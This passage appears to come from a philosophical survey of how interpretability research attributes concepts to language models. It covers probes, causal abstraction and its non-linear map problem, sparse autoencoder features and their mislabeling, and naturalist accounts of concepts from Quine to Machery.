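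No experiment can check every plausible probe and every other property. Harding treats the criteria as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees. Researchers can train several probes for each property, control for the properties used in rival explanations, and compare each edit with random edits of the same size. If they can't find a way to change one property without changing another, it may be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent.

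### Correcting one word

The waltzes example is a toy case, but detailed enough to show what an experiment would involve. Suppose for simplicity that "noun" and "verb" are the only labels, and that probes at some layer predict them well on other sentences. This would meet the information criterion.

To test whether BERT uses information about a word's part of speech, the researcher picks sentences that BERT judges correctly and where the right verdict depends on that information. In one sentence, a probe gives the correct label a probability of 95%. An edit to BERT's internal representation lowers this to 60%, which raises the entropy from 0.29 to 0.97 bits. If BERT becomes less sure about such sentences after the edit, while its verdicts on sentences with other kinds of error stay the same, it uses the information.

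To test for misrepresentation, the researcher returns to the sentence that BERT got wrong. Suppose the probe gives "waltzes" an 80% chance of being a verb and a 20% chance of being a noun. It is a noun, so the divergence from the truth is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits. She then changes the activation in small steps that lower the probe's error, with a penalty for disturbing what other probes predict about the sentence. When the probe gives "noun" 70%, the divergence has fallen to about 0.5 bits. If BERT now assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented "waltzes". Otherwise, her explanation fails for this layer, and she can try another.

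Freiesleben's definition would lead to a similar experiment for different reasons. He leaves open what concepts are and bases his two conditions on roles that nearly everyone agrees they have. A concept applies to some things and not to others, so the part of the model that represents it must be active for its instances (coactivation). Someone who has learned a concept can do certain things with it, so changing that part must affect the model's predictions accordingly (functional role). He sets aside other roles one might require, such as combining with other concepts.

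He also uses "representation" in the sense that applies to scientific models, not minds. For example, the variable m in Newton's law of gravitation represents mass because the law predicts a stronger pull when m is larger. A network can therefore meet his definition without thinking about anything, so a follower of Fodor would object that the definition is not about mental representation.

In Freiesleben's sense, a group of units in BERT would represent "noun" if the units were active for nouns and removing them left BERT unable to make judgements that depend on nouns. "Waltzes" would be a noun that failed to activate them. Freiesleben accepts that representation is rarely perfect, so the units could still represent "noun" despite one failure. But his definition doesn't distinguish a failure that causes errors in the rest of the network from one that has no effect, whereas Harding's correction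 test does.

Freiesleben applies his second condition to the aeroplane detectors of network dissection. One image network had up to 37 units that counted as detecting aeroplanes. In a follow-up study, Bau's group removed units of this kind and found that accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that removing all 37 would probably do little harm, and that the units therefore do not represent the concept. This is plausible but not secure, because if the units are redundant, the remaining ones could compensate when only some are removed. Only removing all 37 at once would show whether he is right about the effect.

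### Swapping states between inputs

Researchers can also take the new state from the network itself. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, copy part of its internal state, and insert it while the network processes another input. Atticus Geiger and colleagues built a theory of explanation called causal abstraction on such swaps. A researcher proposes an algorithm for the task and works out how each swap would change the algorithm's answer. If the network's output always changes in the same way, the algorithm counts as a correct higher-level description of the network.

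In one of their tasks, for example, the network receives four items and has to determine whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. The proposed algorithm compares the items in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

1. Give the network the items A, A, B, B. Both pairs match, so the answer is yes.
2. Give it C, D, E, E. The left pair differs and the right pair matches, so the answer is no.
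3. Run the first input again, but replace the state that supposedly records the left pair with the corresponding state from the second input.
4. The algorithm now has "different" on the left and "same" on the right, so it predicts that the network will answer no.

The share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts is called its interchange intervention accuracy.

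Before the swap, researchers have to find the state that records the left pair, which may be spread over many units. They use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable in the algorithm. They swap the coordinates for the left pair, then apply the reverse function, φ⁻¹, to recover an ordinary activation. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, they fit φ to the result they are looking for, as they do with a probe. They train it until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's, then measure the accuracy on new inputs.

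Harding points out that a swap alone cannot establish misrepresentation. To correct the state for "waltzes", a researcher might replace it with the state from a sentence that has a more ordinary noun in the same place. This counts as a correction only if BERT represented that other noun correctly, which is the sort of thing the experiment was meant to find out. A claim of misrepresentation is about what would have happened if the state had been right, but the swap only shows what would have happened with the state from another sentence. Researchers also need pairs of sentences that differ in a single property, which are hard to construct outside simple examples.

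### Any algorithm can fit

Researchers usually require φ to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that, for any network and any algorithm that satisfy five assumptions, some reversible map makes the network's answer agree with the algorithm's after every swap of states that inputs can produce. The assumptions are:

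1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends, as with sentences.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it without a tie.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for each variable in the right order and at least one spare unit in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

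The proof relies on each activation uniquely identifying its input. A swap creates a combination of coordinates that need not come from any single input. The map can translate each new combination back into any unused activation, and there are always enough unused activations leading to each output. So it can use one that gives the answer the algorithm predicts, whether or not the network ever compares the left pair. Such a map resembles the look-up table in Davies's argument because it handles each case separately.

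The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that an untrained transformer meets the second assumption with probability one if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though in practice such models seem able to produce every word. The proof does not show that anyone could find the map from a limited amount of data, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps.

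Sutter and colleagues first trained a small network on the task with two pairs until it was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the algorithm fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which suggests that the comparisons are harder to find there. With flexible maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the apparent location of the comparisons depended on the map. They then repeated the experiment on a network with random weights, and the most complex map still reached an accuracy above 80% on a task with only two possible answers.

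They obtained a more striking result with Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each prompt introduced two people and stopped just before a name, as in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single inner variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person. Flexible maps matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. They also matched it, less closely, to the two smallest models after full training, although these models never learn the task. The largest model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to this model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training.

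The untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them, but they are still the best reason for doubt. A network with random weights has not learned to work out who received the mango, so the success must come from the map. However, an algorithm that copies the first item before computing the answer stayed at about 50% whichever map they used. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small, but for now they have proved that almost any algorithm fits in principle and only partly demonstrated it in practice.

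Requiring linear maps avoids the problem, but a linear map may miss information that a network stores along a curve. Other researchers have reported, for example, that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a researcher who allows only linear maps may overlook what the network does, while one who allows any map can find whatever she proposed.

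### More than one perfect explanation

Even without flexible maps, several explanations can be consistent with the results of swaps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logical functions simple enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms, looking only at groups of neurons and not at new coordinates. Both fitted perfectly, each in several places.

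They also searched in the opposite direction, first looking for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour alone, and then interpreting the neurons in it. They found many perfect circuits, and a given circuit had several interpretations consistent with its activations. In statistical terms, the explanation is not identifiable, because more than one meets the standards for a good explanation.

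When two procedures fit a network equally well, the choice between them matters more for concept attribution than for prediction. One can compute "exclusive or" as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". Only the first procedure has an intermediate step for "both". If the two fitted a network equally well, we could not use swaps to determine whether it represented "both". Someone who only wanted to predict or control the network could use either description, and Méloux and colleagues regard that pragmatic attitude as one reasonable response. But someone who says that the network has the concept "both" has to reject the second description.

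The tiny networks may exaggerate the problem, since "exclusive or" has only four inputs and so allows few swaps that could distinguish the candidates. A larger task has more inputs, but a larger network also has many more places to find each algorithm, so it is hard to say whether the ambiguity would grow or shrink.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state which explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence. They compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet will reveal the difference, but looking at the filings or weighing them will not. Likewise, what we can learn about a network depends on what we do to it, and the results of everything we have done so far may be compatible with a class of explanations.

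They sort evidence by the three levels of causal claim that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. Take a model that refuses some requests:

| Question | Typical evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go with refusal? | A probe predicts refusal | Whether the model uses them |
| Does changing them change refusal? | Edits change how often the model refuses | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new kinds of request |
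| Would the model have refused this request if they had been different? | Editing this run makes the model refuse | Whether the same holds for other requests |

Adding a direction to the activations may make a model more polite without showing that the model has an internal variable for politeness. Likewise, inserting a state may be enough to change an answer even though the model had other ways of reaching that answer. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. This figure depends on how they ranked words such as "encodes", which some researchers use in a weak sense.

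The claim that BERT misrepresented "waltzes" belongs to the third level, because it concerns what would have happened with that very sentence. Such claims are in one respect easier to test in networks than in people, since a researcher can run the same sentence again with a single activation changed. But the result supports the claim only if she knows what else that change affected. Joshi and colleagues say that such claims need a model that specifies what stays fixed, and Harding tries to specify this by requiring that other probes give the same predictions.

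### Which mappings to allow

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is vacuous without "a priori constraints" on the map. Researchers choose these constraints before the analysis, but they can treat them as hypotheses about how networks store information and give them up if the evidence goes against them. Evidence can bear on some of the proposed constraints much more than on others.

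One proposal is to prefer the simplest map that works, and some of the Pythia results support it. The linear map fit almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own success at the task, as a measurement of what the model has learned should. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition behind this proposal but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

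No experiment can determine how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Researchers faced the same question about probes and never settled it. However, they can test whether a given kind of map is too powerful by trying it on an untrained network, much as Hewitt and Liang tried probes on random labels. If maps of that kind fit an untrained network as well as a trained one, researchers cannot use them to find out what the network learned in training. This control excludes the most flexible maps, but it does not favour linear maps over others that also pass.

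A second proposal, which underlies Harding's stand-in probes, is to allow only maps that reflect what later layers can extract from an activation. This criterion has a clearer rationale than simplicity, since information that no later layer can extract can't affect the output. It also depends on facts about the network. In a transformer, a component typically begins by rescaling the activation and computing weighted sums of it. This gives some support to linear maps when only the next step matters. Several layers together can extract far more, so Harding treats linearity as a provisional limit and says that a full account of which probes are plausible remains an open problem.

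Researchers can test this restriction in part. They can look at an edit's effect on the very next layer, before much processing can disguise it. They can also check whether a swap produces an activation that the network might normally have, since the maps in the theorem may translate a swapped combination into an activation unlike any that an ordinary input produces. In the task with two pairs, a faithful swap should yield an activation similar to those for real inputs with a different left pair and a matching right pair. If a swap yields a very different activation, the later layers may be giving the predicted answer for reasons unrelated to how they normally work.

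The third proposal, that a map should generalise, is the easiest to test. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem amounts to an extreme form of overfitting. Their trained maps worked on new prompts that used names from the training set, so an ordinary test on held-out data would not have revealed the overfitting. Accuracy was low when they trained on one set of names and tested on another. Repeating the test with new names takes little work, and a map can clearly fail it.

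Success would still support a claim only over the range of inputs the researchers varied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, no method can show that a model represents one and not the other, and a map fitted to such data may fail on texts in which only one of them changes. Researchers can test for this by collecting such texts.

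Researchers must also decide which new inputs a map should handle, which depends on the claim they are testing. A variable that records whether the giver was named first or second should work for any pair of names, so the flexible maps' failure with new names counts against the claim that they had found that variable. The failure would not count against the narrower claim that the model stores facts about these particular names. Likewise, a state that represents "noun" should do so for words the researchers did not use when looking for it, because anyone who can apply the concept of a noun can apply it to new words.

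## Features found without a list of concepts

Dictionary learning starts from a network's activations alone, whereas the methods described so far all start from a concept that a researcher has chosen, such as "noun" or "about coffee". Researchers record a very large number of activations, train a second network to rewrite each one as a sum of a few reusable parts, and only then look at what the parts respond to. Since nobody supplies a list of concepts, one might hope that the parts are the network's own units and that the method avoids the choices built into a probe.

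The second network is usually a sparse autoencoder, which consists of an encoder and a decoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the encoder as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

where h is the activation and z is a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature. The function σ removes negative values and leaves most of the list at zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

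ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and z determines how much of each direction goes into the sum. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. S(z) is a penalty on using many features, and λ sets its weight. In the simplest version, S(z) is the sum of the numbers in z. A common variant, TopK, needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest numbers in z.

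In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained several of these networks on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The largest uses an average of about 44 of its 98,304 features to rewrite an activation of 768 numbers.

### What the loss presupposes

These formulas contain no concepts, but they determine what form a concept can take. The decoder can only add up directions, so every feature has to be linear. If a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, no single feature can capture the arrangement. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a cluster of features reproduced it. The penalty is based on the assumption that few features are active at once. The researcher also chooses the number of features before training.

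Linearity and sparsity are hypotheses about networks that may be roughly right, but training makes the dictionary linear and sparse whether or not the network is. This can mislead, as an example from Leask and colleagues shows. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each by its own direction of length one, with all six at right angles. The activation for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. A dictionary of six features can rebuild it perfectly with a coefficient of 1 for each of these two directions, which makes the penalty 2λ. A dictionary of nine features can have one for each combination of colour and shape. Its "blue square" feature points midway between the two original directions and rebuilds the activation perfectly with a single coefficient of √2, which makes the penalty about 1.41λ.

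The dictionary that treats "blue square" as an indivisible unit therefore has the lower loss, although the network in this example represents colour and shape separately. Fodor's condition that complex concepts consist of simpler ones was a claim about minds that evidence could count against. Here the training objective introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and a researcher who found a "blue square" feature could easily mistake that bias for a fact about the network.

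### Where the words come from

A trained dictionary is a long list of numbered directions. To find out what they respond to, researchers mostly use a language model, because nobody can read through millions of features:

1. Collect passages in which the feature is active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a language model and ask it to predict where the feature will be active in other passages.
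4. Score the description by how well the predictions match.

So human concepts still enter the process, but after the measurement instead of before it. The labelling model is limited to words it already has, and it will normally return a description even if no existing word fits. Räz's worry about image networks, that the best explanation in a limited set may still be false, applies here too, although the set is now as large as the labelling model's vocabulary.

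The passages in the first step show what a feature responds to but not what it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this without relying on labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. They used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. The quality of the new passages does not explain these failures, since human judges called 79% of a sample that had failed to activate their features indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that had activated them.

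Only about 6% of the well-labelled features missed half or more, so most labels held up. However, Tian and colleagues excluded nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled because they were too rare or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. They also found that average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

The sparsity penalty is one known cause of such misses. A feature for mathematics may not activate on a passage about algebra if a more specific algebra feature is active, because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two. Someone with the concept of mathematics still applies it to algebra. But when the penalty causes the miss, the gap may be in the dictionary rather than in the network's own treatment of mathematics.

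### Changing the size of the dictionary

If a sparse autoencoder finds the network's own units, the features it finds should not depend much on how many the researcher allowed. Leask and colleagues asked whether the features are canonical, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight dictionaries of features for the same layer of GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

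Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by inserting features from a larger one. An added feature carried new information if the smaller dictionary then rebuilt activations better, and duplicated something already there if it rebuilt them worse. As a shortcut, they counted a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. By this measure, 657 features in the 1,536-feature dictionary had no counterpart in the 768-feature one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary was noticeably worse at rebuilding activations where that feature was active.

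Training another sparse autoencoder on the features' directions tests whether the features break down further. For a dictionary with 49,152 features, this second autoencoder rewrote each direction as a sum of about four from a set of 2,304. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into directions that included "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

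The evidence for incompleteness is strong, since adding the missing features reduced the error. The evidence that features are composite is weaker, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions and was trained with a loss that favored decompositions into a few additive parts. The Einstein result also does not show that the concept of Einstein has parts. Most people's conception of Einstein includes his being a famous scientist born in Germany, but someone could think about him without knowing any of that. A direction close to "scientist" and "Germany" may reflect stored associations of this kind.

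### Changing the random seed

Researchers can also repeat training with different random starting weights and keep everything else the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with dictionaries of 131,000 features for one component of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They found this inconsistency in three language models, and it was worse with TopK than with the simple penalty. They concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a full list of the features the model uses.

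The choice of a dictionary would then be a harmless stipulation. In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) draws a larger conclusion from the seed results: that much of the conceptual structure found in language models is specific to individual models. She writes that cognitive science usually takes a concept to be stable across encounters and individuals. But Paulo and Belrose retrained only the dictionary, not the language model. Their result shows that one network can be described in several ways, but leaves open whether two networks would share concepts.

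Gerasimov and colleagues defend part of the original hope by testing which features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and about 10% were unstable.

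Removing stable features did much more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's prediction of the next word. This was true even though the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the automatic labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% and 32% respectively.

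The unstable features rarely came back individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. That region had fewer dimensions than the one covered by stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They built activations from 100 known directions in a space of 32 dimensions and placed the last 20 directions in a single plane. New dictionaries recovered the first 80 almost every time. Features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane and runs can learn different pairs. When features behave like this, the region is a better candidate for a unit of the network than any feature in it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model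 arises this way.

The number of features that count as stable still depends on the researcher's choices. With the simple penalty, 81% of the features were stable and almost none were unstable, but the dictionary explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Allowing more active features per input improved the reconstruction but reduced stability.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

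Agreement between runs might also come from the method, since all 96 dictionaries shared one loss and saw the same data in the same order. Researchers can check for this by applying the method to an untrained network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), reports that Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and in several settings obtained label scores similar to those for trained models. Even a random network transforms similar inputs in similar ways, so a feature can respond to a word or punctuation mark that the network has learned nothing about. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a concept.

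Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Its features could also get high label scores, but hardly any were stable, so stability, unlike label scores, distinguished the trained network from the untrained one. This is the best evidence that stable features reflect something GPT-2 learned, because the loss alone did not make features recur.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the network. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), Korznikov's team froze the encoder or decoder at its random starting values and found that the resulting features did about as well as fully trained ones at predicting labels or editing a model's behaviour. Among many thousands of directions, some may be useful for almost any purpose by luck, so success at prediction or editing does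 not show that training found the right directions. This result does not undermine the recurrence of features across seeds, which is a different kind of evidence. But as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, recurrence does not show that anyone has interpreted the feature correctly.

### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested interpretations against Freiesleben's two conditions, coactivation and functional role. They used ready-made dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features each, and labels written by a language model.

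Feature 9463 in layer 18 mostly fit its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It responded to "coffee" and "espresso" in English and to coffee passages in German and Japanese, but not to "ristretto" or "portafilter". Without intervention, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model continued with coffee instead. Weakening the feature removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

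Feature 30028 in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they strongly suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead.

The activation and intervention results agree with each other, and both contradict the label. The feature apparently tracks the letters "coff", which the model processes as one piece of text. It would pass Freiesleben's test for that piece of text and fail it for coffee. Someone who had tried only sentences about drinks would have found that the feature was active for coffee and that suppressing it removed the word "coffee", and would have concluded that both conditions held. Whether a feature appears to meet the definition therefore depends on the range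 of cases tested. The feature's position may explain its behavior, since layer 29 is close to the output, where the model must select the next piece of text. If so, the feature is an ordinary part of producing words, and its label is misleading.

Other labels failed in different ways. A feature labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did activate on "cup of poison". A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on 97% of all text. Layer 18 had five coffee features with different labels, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten phrases to suit each label. For three of the five sets, a feature with a different label responded most strongly.

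Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often labels are wrong. They argue that for safety purposes a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern, which is reasonable for someone who wants to rely on every label. When judging whether a particular network has a particular concept, the general failure rate matters less than whether researchers have tried to refute the label for that concept with cases like the coffin.

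Steering can mislead too. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that had been inactive before the edit, so the change did not reveal how the model normally reached its answer.

### Causes without a steering direction

Ronge and colleagues also found that effects did not grow smoothly with the strength of an intervention. The model normally named baseball when asked for its favourite sport. A small push on a tennis feature changed the answer to soccer, and doubling the push changed it to tennis. They suggest that researchers should focus less on what a feature represents and more on whether its effects on the output are predictable.

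Hoang and colleagues measured how predictable those effects are. They took a feature that was active in many prompts, removed it in each one, and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next words changed. If a feature's effect is predictable, the changes should point in the same direction every time. They tested three kinds of dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with two groups of features. One group helped the model recall which country a city is in. The other was active when the model had to follow a pattern given in the prompt, such as repeating the word that had followed an earlier sequence.

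Features in the second group clearly affected accuracy in one task, where the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to pairs of words. Removing nine of them at once cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other features that were similarly active left it at 94% on average. Yet only three of the 239 features selected for such tasks, and 25 of the 10,632 country features with enough data, had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. About a fifth of the country features had effects confined to a few directions, and most of the rest showed no pattern that the method could classify.

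The unclassified effects in that last group may have a structure that the tests were not designed to find. Hoang and colleagues also studied only one layer of one small model, with at most 64 prompts per feature. But their main finding, that a feature can be interpretable and causally important without providing a stable direction for steering, does not depend on how one classifies the difficult cases.

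A feature's effect on the output can vary between prompts without counting against the claim that the network has a concept. A feature that helps the model copy a word must raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Concepts also have varying effects on most philosophical accounts. Evans required that a thinker use one ability in many thoughts, and the thoughts that coffee is cold and that the neighbours hate coffee lead to different next words. A state that always pushed the output the same way would look more like a habit of saying "coffee" than a concept of coffee. It is sensible to require a consistent effect from a feature used to control a model, but making this a criterion for concepts requires a separate argument.

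### Teaching a concept and reporting it

Two other lines of work test candidate concepts by using them outside the dictionary. Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They kept the concepts that another network could learn and taught these to grandmasters.

This standard is empirical because a candidate can fail it. It does not require a label, since a student can learn from chess positions without having a word for what they share. It also gives some protection against artifacts of the method, because a direction that only reflected a random seed would be unlikely to help anyone else choose a move.

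The teachability standard assumes that concepts are public, as Fodor's list does, and that choosing better moves shows someone has acquired one. Räz's objection about examples applies to the second assumption, since a grandmaster might improve by forming a different concept that happens to lead to the same moves. Assuming that concepts are public excludes in advance any concept that only AlphaZero could have. Peacocke held that there may be concepts humans are too limited to acquire, and if he is right, a test that depends on human pupils will miss them. Teachability is therefore better as a sufficient condition than as a necessary one.

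Gurnee and colleagues (2026) study what a model can put into words. Their central claim is the paper's title, "Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models". Shani lists the paper among attempts to find concepts in models that are already trained. "Global workspace" comes from a theory in cognitive science, which holds that some information in the mind becomes available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest stays within specialised processes.

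If a concept must be available for report, a representation doesn't qualify just because it affects behaviour. English speakers, for example, can tell /r/ from /l/ using representations that they can't report. Researchers applying this criterion to a language model have to show that the state causes the report, because a model trained on a lot of text about coffee can produce fluent text about it whatever a particular direction in its activations does.

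The criterion also assumes that concepts are closely tied to language, though less closely than Davidson held. Psychologists who attribute concepts to infants and animals would reject it as a general condition, because their subjects give no reports. Applied strictly, it would also deny concepts to AlphaZero, which produces moves but no words, even if a grandmaster has learned a concept from it.

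## Naturalised epistemology: the nature of concepts as something to discover

For a naturalist, asking what a concept is resembles asking what gold is. People who use the word competently can be wrong about the answer, and research can correct them. For example, developmental psychologists explain much of what infants do by crediting them with concepts. Someone who had defined concepts in terms of verbal report could still accept that infants have none, but a naturalist would be more likely to conclude that the definition is wrong.

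### Quine's turn to psychology

This view usually starts from Quine's *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969). Quine divided epistemology, the theory of knowledge, into a conceptual side, which explains what sentences mean, and a doctrinal side, which justifies believing them. Empiricists had hoped to base both on sense experience. Quine thought the doctrinal side had made no progress since David Hume, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. On the conceptual side, Rudolf Carnap had tried in 1928 to translate every sentence about the world into the vocabulary of experience, logic and set theory.

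Quine argued that translating sentences about physical objects into sentences about experience was hopeless too. A typical sentence about physical objects yields predictions about experience only as part of a larger body of theory. This is the source of the Duhem–Quine problem that Lovering and Pavlick faced with their causality test. Without a translation, Carnap's construction would only be a made-up account of how experience supports science. Quine thought it better to "settle for psychology" and find out how people actually get from experience to science.

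The essay also casts doubt on a distinction that many a priori criteria need. Quine wanted to separate the information that goes into understanding a sentence from whatever else a speaker knows, but he doubted that anyone could do this objectively for information the whole community shares. For example, everyone agrees that there have been black dogs, but nobody would count this as part of what "dog" means. If he is right, we cannot tell by reflection which inferences belong to the concept of coffee and which only to the common conception of it. Peacocke can draw the distinction for "and", because people find certain inferences with it compelling for no further reason. Quine's doubt would explain why nobody has produced a similar list of inferences for "coffee".

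Quine hoped psychologists would find the building blocks of perception by experiment. We hear endless variations of speech sounds as approximations to about thirty norms, and he guessed that perception in general has a limited alphabet of this kind, partly universal and partly dependent on culture. Researchers who look for features in a network's activations have a similar hope. Like them, Quine did not list the elements in advance, though he assumed there would be fairly few.

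Quine's proposal has a radical and a moderate reading. Kornblith, in *What Is Naturalistic Epistemology?*, uses the term "replacement thesis" for the view that psychological questions may replace epistemological ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* contrasts this with cooperative naturalism, in which philosophers keep their questions but let scientific results influence the answers. It adds that very few naturalists now accept the position Quine seemed to defend. His essay gives the moderate reading some support, since he allowed that imagined reconstructions could still offer hints about real psychological processes.

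On the radical reading, we would stop asking whether a network has the concept of coffee and only describe how its activations produce text. On the moderate reading, we would keep the question but let findings about people, animals and networks change what counts as an answer.

### Studying the thing itself

Kornblith defended the most developed method for doing this in his book *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002). He compared the philosopher to a rock collector who gathers samples of an interesting stone. At first she picks out obvious cases, without knowing what they have in common. She then examines the stones to learn what unites them, and may throw out some samples and accept others she had passed over. She would learn much less by examining her own idea of the stone.

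According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalized Epistemology*, traditional epistemologists test definitions of knowledge by describing possible cases and consulting their intuitions about whether these would be knowledge. Kornblith instead looked at how biologists use animals' knowledge of their surroundings to explain how the animals survive. He concluded that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. Other naturalists objected that the traditional accounts made knowledge so intellectual that children and animals could not have it, much as Davidson denied that animals have concepts.

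Applied to concepts, the method would have four steps:

1. Collect clear cases. An adult who recognises coffee, talks about it and makes plans involving it has the concept of coffee. A talking clock does not have the concept of noon.
2. Find out what explains the abilities in the clear cases.
3. Revise the definition to fit the explanation, even if this means dropping some of the original cases.
4. Apply the revised definition to cases that were unclear at the start, such as language models.

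At the second step, the naturalist would treat the conditions that philosophers proposed as hypotheses. If the ability to recombine a concept explained most of what people do with it, that would support making recombination a criterion. If some children used a concept successfully for years in only a few combinations, the naturalist could weaken the condition. A follower of Evans could not weaken it for that reason, because on Evans's view the children's behaviour would show only that they did not yet have the concept.

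### Three kinds where psychologists expected one

Someone who looks for what unites a sample may find that nothing does, as Edouard Machery concluded about concepts in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). He started from psychologists' use of "concept" for a body of knowledge that people keep in long-term memory and use by default when they categorise things, draw inferences or understand language. He asked whether these bodies of knowledge form a natural kind, a class whose members share many properties for some underlying reason, so that scientists can study a few and generalise to the rest.

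Machery argued that people store at least three sorts of knowledge about the same category. A prototype records what members are typically like. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) gives an example of the effects of typicality, which prototypes help to explain: people take longer to classify an eel as a fish than to classify a trout as one. An exemplar is a memory of a particular member, such as a neighbour's dog. A theory is knowledge about what causes or explains the category's properties. In an experiment by Lance Rips, people judged a round object three inches across to be more similar to an American quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, because they knew that mints make quarters in a fixed size.

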